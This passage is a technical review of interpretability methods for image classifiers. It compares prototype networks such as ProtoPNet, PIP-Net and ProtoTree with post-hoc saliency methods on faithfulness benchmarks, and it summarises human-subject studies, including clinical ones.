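PIP-Net is designed to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the two differ because earlier designs learn prototypes from class labels alone. Their example is a set of drawings of two children who are happy if the sun or a dog is present, and sad otherwise. A network that only has to separate happy from sad can classify the drawings correctly with one prototype for both the sun and the dog, even though a person wouldn't say they look alike.

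PIP-Net's pretraining therefore uses pairs of altered photographs instead of class labels, and its alignment loss stays in use once training with labels begins. This directly trains the network to meet the second half of the assumption, that patches which look alike should match, at least for the kinds of alteration the developers choose. The first half is supported only indirectly, by a penalty on unused prototypes that encourages the network to spread different things over different prototypes. One prototype can still cover both a dog and the sun.

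Nauta and colleagues report that PIP-Net's prototypes correspond well to the annotated parts of birds, which is evidence that each prototype tends to match one part. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and on bone X-rays, then gave them photographs of birds. The photographs showed no skin lesions or bone fractures, so the networks should have found little to match, but they accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar. The PIP-Net that Nauta and colleagues trained on pets rejected most bird photographs, so the ability to reject unfamiliar images seems to vary a great deal with the images and the training.

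Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, separate colour from the other properties by building a network with two branches. One branch sees a grey version of the photograph and looks for shapes and textures. The other sees the photograph shrunk to a grid of 28 by 28 coloured squares and processes each square alone, so it can respond to colour but not to shape. At each position, the network multiplies the two scores:

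match = shape and texture score × colour score

If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the match is only 0.18, and the reader can see that the colour didn't match. For each species, the network finds the best match for each of 12 parts and averages the 12 scores. A separate part-finding network guides the training so that, for example, a given prototype covers the head in every species.

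This separation is part of the architecture, so it doesn't depend on how training turns out. But it is incomplete, because a grey photograph still shows how light or dark each region is. The branch for shape and texture can still distinguish a black wing from a white one, which most people would call a difference in colour. Pach and colleagues also note that the design can't separate shape from texture.

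To test how much the networks rely on colour, they changed the hues in CUB photographs while keeping the brightness that people perceive:

| Network | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy after the hue change |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's grey branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

PIP-Net therefore depends heavily on colour, although its pictures don't separate colour from shape. Birdwatchers use colour too, so this isn't a flaw in itself. The grey branch is designed to be unaffected by colour. On unaltered photographs, the full network is less than two points more accurate than the grey branch on birds, and no more accurate on cars. Compared with PIP-Net's published results, LucidPPN is about three points less accurate on birds and about three points more accurate on cars and flowers.

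Pach and colleagues also asked 60 people, 30 for each network, to guess which of two species the network had predicted. Participants were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net. The one-sided p-value was 0.044, which is only modest evidence of an improvement. The study included only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the separated colours help people notice mistakes.

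### Do prototypes stay on the same part?

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scores that a program can compute. CUB includes marked positions for 15 parts of each bird, such as the breast and the eye. For every match, the program draws a 72-by-72-pixel box around the highest point of the enlarged similarity map and lists the marked parts inside the box.

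- **Consistency score:** the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species. If a species has 30 test photographs, the head has to be in the box in at least 24 of them.
- **Stability score:** the share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the program adds random noise, averaged over all prototypes.

Huang and colleagues tested several designs with five backbones. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

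| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

By this measure, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes don't stay on one part. ProtoTree does worst, and weak training doesn't explain this. With the iNaturalist backbone, ProtoTree reaches 82.2% accuracy but only 16.4% consistency and 18.4% stability.

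However, ProtoTree's low scores may be partly due to how they were measured. The box relies on the same enlarged map that did barely better than random in the deletion test on ProtoTree, so it may be in the wrong place even when the prototype consistently responds to one part. The definition also uses photographs of the prototype's own species, but ProtoTree's prototypes don't belong to any species, so its scores must depend on some adaptation of the method.

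Huang and colleagues made two main changes to ProtoPNet and improved both scores. They trained the deep layers to preserve the pattern of similarities between positions found in the shallow layers, where each position still describes a small region. They also let each prototype count only towards its own species, so that a wing prototype no longer has to avoid matching nearly identical wings on other species. With a ResNet-34 backbone, consistency rose from ProtoPNet's 15.1% to 70.6%. Most of this gain came before either change, from a different similarity formula, an extra loss term and new training settings, which together raised consistency to 52.9%.

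A high consistency score shows that a prototype matches the same part of the bird each time, but not that its picture resembles that part. A headlight prototype that matched the eye of every least auklet would be perfectly consistent. The scores can detect prototypes that shift from head to belly, but not the problem that the car prototypes exposed.

Prototypes added after training can score higher on consistency and stability than prototypes built into the network from the start. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) adds only three prototypes per class to ordinary trained classifiers. With four of the backbones, its consistency scores were 4 to 9 points higher than those of earlier built-in designs. Its stability scores were 11 to 24 points higher with a slightly different set of four.

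## How faithful are built-in and post-hoc explanations when both are measured?

Consistency and stability scores compare one set of prototypes with another, so comparing prototypes with saliency maps requires a measure that applies to both. Researchers usually remove part of an image and check whether the explanation predicted the effect on the class score.

### What the main post-hoc methods compute

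The simplest saliency maps use the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so they show the effect of tiny changes to a pixel but can miss the effect of larger ones. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from black to half brightness, then levels off. At full brightness the derivative is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the score to 0.

Integrated Gradients corrects this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and turning it gradually into the photograph:

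contribution of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × average derivative along the way

In the example, the derivative is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the pixel gets full credit. The pixels' contributions add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline, but they depend on the user's choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero credit, even if it is part of a black wing that identifies the bird.

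Grad-CAM works on the backbone's final grid. For each feature, it averages the derivative of the class score over the grid to get a weight, then computes the weighted sum of the features at each position. In an ordinary classifier that averages its latent patches, this sum is exactly proportional to each patch's contribution to the class score. Grad-CAM then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the map. Enlarging the map can misplace the evidence, for the same reason as in ProtoPNet's pictures.

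LIME and SHAP need only the network's outputs. LIME hides random sets of regions, records the class score each time, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is typically a linear regression that gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original (*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, 2025). SHAP estimates each region's Shapley value, as ProtoPFaith does for the pixels behind a prototype match.

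Both methods summarise a region with one number, which hides how regions interact. Suppose a network gives a score of 6 when both the beak and the wing are visible, and 0 otherwise. SHAP gives each part 3 points. A linear regression that weights all four combinations equally also gives each part 3, and predicts a score of 4.5 for the whole bird. Neither result shows that either part alone scores 0. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that both methods also often treat features as independent when they are strongly related.

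In their work on language models, Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, because ordinary training doesn't tie the prediction to variables a person can read. Each method therefore has to be tested on the network it is used to explain.

### Maps that survived scrambled weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) provided the classic evidence against some saliency methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially.

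Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained network.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions disappeared almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so the map partly reproduces the photograph.

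In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new images. Yet their Integrated Gradients maps for handwritten digits still showed the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

Later work found problems with the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for a random one. Its original failure may therefore depend partly on the task.

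*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that pure noise scores very well on the test. Two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity, so a method that produces noisy maps seems highly sensitive to the weights.

They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output, so it should stay blank on the map. Some networks also have connections that copy values past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the class scores. In their own test, which blurred parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its ranking in the randomisation test.

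The argument about lower layers doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps persisted even when every layer was randomised. The randomisation test can still detect a method that ignores the network, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the test to their Hindered Transformer, its built-in maps changed strongly. This suggests the maps do more than detect edges, but not that they rank the regions correctly.

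### Why a fair comparison is hard

To compare whole explanations, a deletion test tracks the class score instead of the similarity to one prototype. It removes the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the score falls. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image, adds the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the score rises. Both tests give the network images unlike any it was trained on. If the score falls after a black square covers a bird's head, the network may have lost evidence or may be reacting to the square itself.

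Retraining the network on altered images reduces this problem but can create another. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) explain in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. For example, if a map outlines a heron perfectly, deleting the area it marks leaves a heron-shaped hole. Retraining separately for each method also means that the methods no longer explain the same network.

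Faithfulness scores for built-in and post-hoc explanations are hard to compare when the explanations describe different networks. A ProtoPNet explanation describes a ProtoPNet, while a Grad-CAM map might describe an ordinary ResNet-50. If the ProtoPNet explanation scores higher, either the explanation is better or the network is easier to explain. Deletion scores also depend on how confident a network is, so two networks that use the same evidence can get different scores.

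*Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes IA-ViT, a design that falls between built-in and post-hoc explanation. IA-ViT has a predictor and an interpreter trained on the same backbone. The predictor uses the class token, while the interpreter uses the image patches and learns to reproduce the predictor's class probabilities. Another training term aligns the interpreter's attention with the backbone's. The explanation is a map of the interpreter's attention.

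*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that IA-ViT clearly outperforms post-hoc methods on deletion and insertion tests. But the predictor doesn't use the interpreter's output, so the architecture can't guarantee that the two rely on the same evidence. Attention may also be a poor guide to the interpreter's reasoning. Mondal and Jagtap describe experiments in which Jain and colleagues moved language models' attention to entirely different words and the predictions hardly changed.

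### Removing parts from synthetic birds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids unnatural deletions by using birds drawn by a program. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen from 26 part designs. The program can draw the same bird without its beak, for example, and leave no hole in the image. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered test images resemble what the network was trained on.

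To compare different kinds of explanation, the researchers convert each one into an importance score for every part, usually by adding up the map's values on that part. They then measure three properties on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness:** whether the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts.
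- **Correctness:** whether the explanation ranks the parts in the order of their actual effects on the class score.
- **Contrastivity:** whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

For correctness, the program removes one part at a time and records how far the score falls. It then computes the rank correlation r between these drops and the importance scores, averages r over the test images, and converts it:

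correctness = (1 + average r) / 2

If an explanation ranks the five parts correctly except for swapping the two most important, r is 0.9 and its correctness is 0.95. Random rankings would average 0.5 on correctness, as would guesses on contrastivity.

ProtoPNet came last in the published results, with a correctness of 0.24. That corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so its explanations would have tended to rank the parts backwards. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this to an error in the benchmark's code. Correcting the error raised correctness to 0.75, and also replacing the rectangles with the full similarity maps raised it to 0.83.

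The table includes their corrections. The completeness scores for ProtoPNet combine the separate measurements that they list.

| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos | Built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in, rectangles | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in, similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
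| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | Relevance propagation | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

BagNet has the best average, at 0.90, but two post-hoc methods, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and relevance propagation on the transformer, come close at 0.86. LIME scores between 0.86 and 0.91 on completeness but has no scores for the other two properties, because it only marks regions as important or unimportant.

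The choice of network matters about as much as the kind of explanation. Grad-CAM's correctness is 0.75 on VGG-16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50, a gap nearly as large as the one between BagNet and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. BagNet also has an advantage in this test because it adds up evidence from small regions, so one importance score per part describes it well. Such scores are a less accurate summary of a network that responds to combinations of parts, however good the explanation method is.

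With the corrections, ProtoPNet ranks a bird's parts better than most of the post-hoc methods, but its contrastivity is still poor. Its explanations for two species often fail to highlight the parts that belong to each. Its good correctness score may not carry over to other backbones. Opłatek and colleagues trained their own networks and used their own version of the benchmark. They measured a correctness of 0.73 for a ProtoPNet on ResNet-50, but only 0.48 on VGG-19 and 0.49 on DenseNet-169, no better than a random ranking.

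The three scores also don't measure the half of a ProtoPNet explanation that compares the new image with a training image. Hesse and colleagues checked 1,000 of these matches separately and found that the two highlighted patches shared at least one type of part, such as a beak, in only 510. In the test images, 26.3% of the patches contained no part of the bird. The rectangles that mark the patches may cause some of these mismatches, since Xu-Darme and colleagues found that such rectangles often show the evidence in the wrong place.

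FunnyBirds included no prototype trees, and scoring one would be awkward, because an absent part has no region whose importance could be measured.

### The same idea on real photographs

A drawn bird is much simpler than a photograph, so Hesse and colleagues adapted the test to ImageNet. They divide each photograph into 16 squares and fine-tune each network on a mix of intact photographs and photographs with one random square missing. Because the missing square is random, its position can't reveal the class. They then black out one square at a time and measure how far the class score falls. They score each explanation by the rank correlation between these drops and the importance it assigns to the squares.

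| Network | Explanation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.797 |
| B-cos | Built-in | 0.314 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.127 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that intrinsically explainable models outperform post-hoc methods by a large margin. This is true of BagNet, which is more than eight percentage points less accurate than the ResNet-50, but the B-cos network is only slightly ahead of the best post-hoc method. Its small lead fits the known limit of its pixel contributions, which are exact for a given photograph but don't predict the score when that photograph is altered.

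The ranking of post-hoc methods also depends on the test. Grad-CAM does best in the older deletion test, which removes more and more of the image, but Integrated Gradients overtakes it when the network has been trained on images with missing squares. The better baseline for Integrated Gradients also changes, from black on FunnyBirds to random on ImageNet. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) found the same reversal, though it altered the synthetic birds in other ways than the benchmark's usual removal of parts. So a developer can't pick the best method for a new network from a published ranking.

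Recent evaluations provide little evidence on how faithful prototype explanations are compared with post-hoc ones. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, but compared them only with each other. Results from BagNet and from Tomczyk and colleagues' IsoPartFormer suggest that limiting what each piece of evidence can depend on improves faithfulness more than illustrating that evidence with an image.

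### Sparse features inside a vision transformer

Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP connect the input to the output without describing the steps between them. Other post-hoc methods try to reconstruct those steps. Because single numbers in a feature vector often mix several meanings, these methods first separate the meanings with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each vector x as a combination of a few entries from a long list of features:

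z = the k largest entries of W(x − b), with the others set to zero

x ≈ Vz + b

Training adjusts W, V and b to make the reconstruction as close to x as possible. Because only k features are active at once, each is more likely to have a single meaning.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied this to every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, and one in a later layer detects the foreheads of various animals. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than single neurons. Features in the middle layers, such as one for the space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

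To explain a prediction, the program picks the features in the last layer that most affect the class score. It then moves back one layer at a time, picking the features that most affect those it has already chosen. The result is a circuit, a small network of features that leads from the image to the class. The program estimates these effects from derivatives, because removing each feature in turn would take too long.

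The researchers test a circuit by measuring how much of the class score it preserves:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with no features) / (full score − score with no features)

Here, "no features" means that every feature has its typical value instead of its value for this photograph. If the full score is 10, the score with no features is 2 and the score with the circuit alone is 9, the faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%.

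The average score across 1,500 ImageNet photographs and a range of circuit sizes was 94.1% for a standard vision transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Random circuits scored about 30%. This measure compares only outputs, so it is closer to fidelity than to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. The researchers therefore also removed a circuit's features in one layer and found that the activity of its features in later layers fell by about 54%, so the links in the circuit are at least partly real.

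Unlike a prototype path, a circuit explains an already trained network without changing it, and describes the layers that a prototype network leaves opaque. Circuits can also help with repairs. For example, researchers edited features to make ImageNet classifiers rely less on misleading clues.

A path through a greedy ProtoTree fully determines the class with about eight tests, whereas a circuit only approximates the score. The researchers average each feature over the whole photograph to keep the circuits small, so a circuit doesn't show where the evidence was. As with prototypes, a person has to guess from example images what a circuit's features mean.

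The two approaches could be combined. Sparse autoencoders trained on the backbone of a prototype network might show which features make a patch match its prototype, and whether those features describe the bird or the grass beside it.

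## Do people understand or decide better with built-in explanations?

A deletion test can show whether an explanation reflects what a network used, but not whether it helps people. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021; not the Kim who designed ViT-NeT) were the first to test ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people, in *HIVE*. They ran 19 studies with 950 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each study tested one method on one task with 50 people, who on average knew little about machine learning.

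The four methods were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM, the only post-hoc method of the four. There were two main tasks:

- **Agreement:** participants saw a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right.
- **Distinction:** participants saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct.

The researchers hid the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations instead of what they knew about birds. The table gives the results on CUB. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

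| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. But no group judged predictions without explanations, because the class names were hidden and there would have been nothing to judge. So the figures can't show that the explanations made people more trusting. Some participants may simply say yes to most questions.

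The gap between the first two columns is more informative, because a habit of saying yes would raise both. People accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones by 20 percentage points with ProtoPNet, 18 with BagNet, five with Grad-CAM and three with ProtoTree. On this measure, two of the three built-in designs helped people more than Grad-CAM, the post-hoc method.

Grad-CAM did best in the distinction task, but its lead is less impressive than it looks. When the network had misclassified the photograph, participants picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When asked instead which class the network had predicted for such photographs, they were right 53.6% of the time. So the maps often revealed the network's prediction, which helps people find the correct class only when the network is right.

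With BagNet, accuracy on misclassified photographs fell from 45.6% to 32.0%. Kim and colleagues didn't run this test for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so it is unknown whether prototypes would have helped people find the correct class when the network chose the wrong one.

BagNet's result is surprising because its class scores are sums of the evidence on its maps, so participants only had to pick the map with the most evidence to find the network's choice. They had to estimate the sums by eye, and they chose correctly for only 50.4% of correctly classified photographs, probably because the maps for the leading classes looked alike.

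### Why people did badly with ProtoTree

ProtoTree's low score in the distinction task is hard to compare with the other methods' scores because its participants had a different task. People in pilot studies found the full tree overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the network's answers for all but the last two tests on the path. Participants answered those two themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph, and their answers led to one of four classes.

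The 33.8% therefore measures how often people gave the network's answer twice in a row. If the two answers were independent, people agreed with the network on about 58% of single tests (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing. The result provides little evidence about whether a complete path, with the network's own answers filled in, helps people judge a prediction.

In the agreement task, people did see the network's answers, and their overall accuracy was still 53.6%. In another version, where they marked the first step of the path they disagreed with, accuracy was 52.8%. Neither figure differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

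Participants could follow a simple decision tree. They first practised on one with two levels, and 86.5% of their answers to questions about it were correct. But they couldn't follow the network's judgement of whether a part was present. Their ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings instead and found no significant relationship.

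This agrees with the laboratory evidence that networks and people judge similarity differently, but the figure of 0.06 may exaggerate the gap. In the ProtoTree path that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce from this study, every match scored at least 0.96 out of 1. If most of the scores were this close together, they could hardly correlate with anything, even if people had found every match convincing.

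### How much accuracy people would give up

At the end of each study, participants stated how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it from the network with explanations.

| Imagined use | Extra accuracy required |
|---|---|
| Identifying birds (low risk) | 6.2 points |
| Automatic grocery checkout (medium risk) | 8.2 points |
| Recognising the scene around a self-driving car (high risk) | 10.9 points |

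Surprisingly, people were willing to give up more accuracy to keep the explanations when mistakes were dangerous. The question was hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the extra errors. People also answered it just after a task in which the explanations had helped them only modestly in spotting mistakes. Their answers are evidence that they want explanations, but don't show whether they benefit from them.

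Users of a bird identification app also liked prototypes. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The interviewees, who ranged from beginners to people who work with birds, compared four kinds of explanation, and 14 of them named prototypes as a favourite. Several said that birdwatchers teach each other in the same way, by pointing out parts. Opinions of heat maps were mixed, and a common complaint was that they just highlighted the bird.

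The researchers had no access to Merlin's network, so they made mock-ups of the explanations. The interviews therefore show that people like the format, but not how they would respond to the odd matches that a real network produces. Two interviewees raised the concern that a convincing explanation would make users more likely to believe a wrong identification, and one added that learners would pick up false knowledge.

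### A second study with different questions

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE's design. HIVE tested only two prototype networks, on one collection of photographs. It asked for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people interpret the scale differently. It hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores, which the network uses to make its predictions. It also marked matches with the standard rectangles, which can include much more than the region that matched.

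The objection to the rectangles is serious, especially for ProtoTree, because the deletion tests showed that its rectangles are often in the wrong place. Participants may have rejected some matches because the rectangles were misplaced, even though the network had compared two sensible parts.

Davoodi and colleagues therefore outlined the most strongly matching area instead. They trained six prototype networks with the same type of backbone on CUB, Stanford Cars and ImageNet images of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They also included ACE, a method that finds recurring image segments without class labels and doesn't classify anything. Their participants were Mechanical Turk workers too, but had to get a perfect score on a qualification test, and two of every ten questions checked whether they were paying attention.

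The workers judged whether the outlined part of a training image was a good reason for naming the object, and whether a prototype and its match in a new image showed the same thing. They also guessed which class a network had predicted after seeing its ten strongest matches.

| Method | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Network's prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
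| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | Not applicable |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People approved of almost 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes but only 35% of its matches. This supports HIVE's finding about similarity, even though the two studies used different pictures and questions. The other networks did little better, and people judged fewer than half of each network's matches to be similar. A reader who sees only a printed tree, with one good picture at each node, would overrate it.

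Workers could have produced the much better results in the last column without understanding the matches. Beside each of the ten matches, the sheet listed the prototype's class number and a relative confidence. If seven of the ten matches belonged to class 12, a worker could answer "12" without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's prototypes are shared between classes, so each came with three class numbers, which made counting harder, and accuracy fell to 48.8%.

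The figures show that people can follow ProtoPNet's final step, a sum of points, when they see the scores. This answers the objection about hidden scores only for the question of what the network predicted, because Davoodi and colleagues didn't ask whether the prediction was right.

They also used only images for which the ten strongest matches reproduced the network's prediction. On CUB, ten matches did this for most of ProtoPNet's predictions but only 12% of ProtoPool's. Even 100 of ProtoPool's 202 prototypes reproduced only 39% of its predictions.

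Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of this part because a path doesn't fit the format and they consider HIVE's tests sufficient. They write that HIVE found the tree structure interpretable. That is true of HIVE's two-level practice tree, but people who judged real ProtoTree paths did no better than chance.

*EPIC* (2025) adds prototypes to a network that is already trained, so its explanations are post-hoc. Participants accepted the network's correct predictions more often than chance on both CUB and ImageNet but, as in earlier work, had trouble identifying the wrong ones. This difficulty therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the prototypes are built in.

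### Do prototypes help clinicians?

Someone with medical training might use a prototype better than an online worker would, because they know which features of a scan or recording matter. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest improvement. Its network classifies electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, by comparing them with those of earlier patients.

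Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Half of the professionals, chosen at random, had the network's help the first time, and the rest had it the second time. All eight were more accurate with help, averaging 71% compared with 47% without it.

The help consisted of a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's class predictions. Nobody saw the bar chart alone, so the study can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the prototype rather than from seeing an accurate network's predictions.

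Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of a network's estimates from the effect of its explanations. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, using 65 images in each of three stages. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the network's estimates in the second, and saw its explanations as well in the third. The network was a modified ProtoPNet that treats age ranges of about two weeks as classes. The researchers removed its smaller weights so that four prototypes covered 80% of its reasoning on average.

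| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates within the network's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |

The network's predictions reduced the clinicians' error by almost eight days. Adding explanations reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which is not statistically significant. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence by a small but statistically significant amount. They did not significantly affect the clinicians' trust in the network or how closely they followed it. The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

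The effect of explanations varied widely between people. With them, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had tended to improve. But neither age, experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use these to decide who should see the explanations. One participant complained that the highlighted regions were often unrelated to the test image.

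This study of ten people is too small to rule out a useful effect. The ten individual changes in error give a 95% confidence interval that runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for part of the small gain. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age from measurements, so none of the participants had been trained to judge it by eye.

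There is very little other evidence of this kind. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging, 26 of which offer explanations based on image parts or whole cases. Only two of the 26 tested the explanations on people. One was the fetal ultrasound study, and the other tested them on one medical student and one non-expert.

According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues gave some radiologists local explanations, based on features of the image in front of them, and others global explanations based on prototypes. Those given local explanations became more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those given prototypes. This result may not apply to ProtoPNet, because its matches mark a region of the new image and are therefore local explanations.

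Studies of other kinds of explanation show that more trust does not necessarily mean better decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found that explanations increased trust in four of them. More trust is useful only if the AI is right. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% agreed an AI should explain its diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

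Explanations can also help doctors resist incorrect recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

An example from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) suggests how this can happen. The network wrongly classified a benign lump as malignant, and seven of the eight doctors in the study thought its attention map highlighted the wrong region. Seven kept their original benign diagnosis, and one changed to malignant. The doctors could reject the prediction because its explanation looked wrong. The map could have highlighted the lump even though the prediction was wrong, and then they would have had no such warning.

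## What does built-in interpretability cost, and how far does it scale?

Participants in the HIVE studies said they would give up 6 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, on average, to keep an explanation. The measured drop in accuracy is usually smaller, but interpretable networks can also take more effort to train and run more slowly, and their explanation of the same photograph can change each time they are retrained.

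### Accuracy on the same backbone

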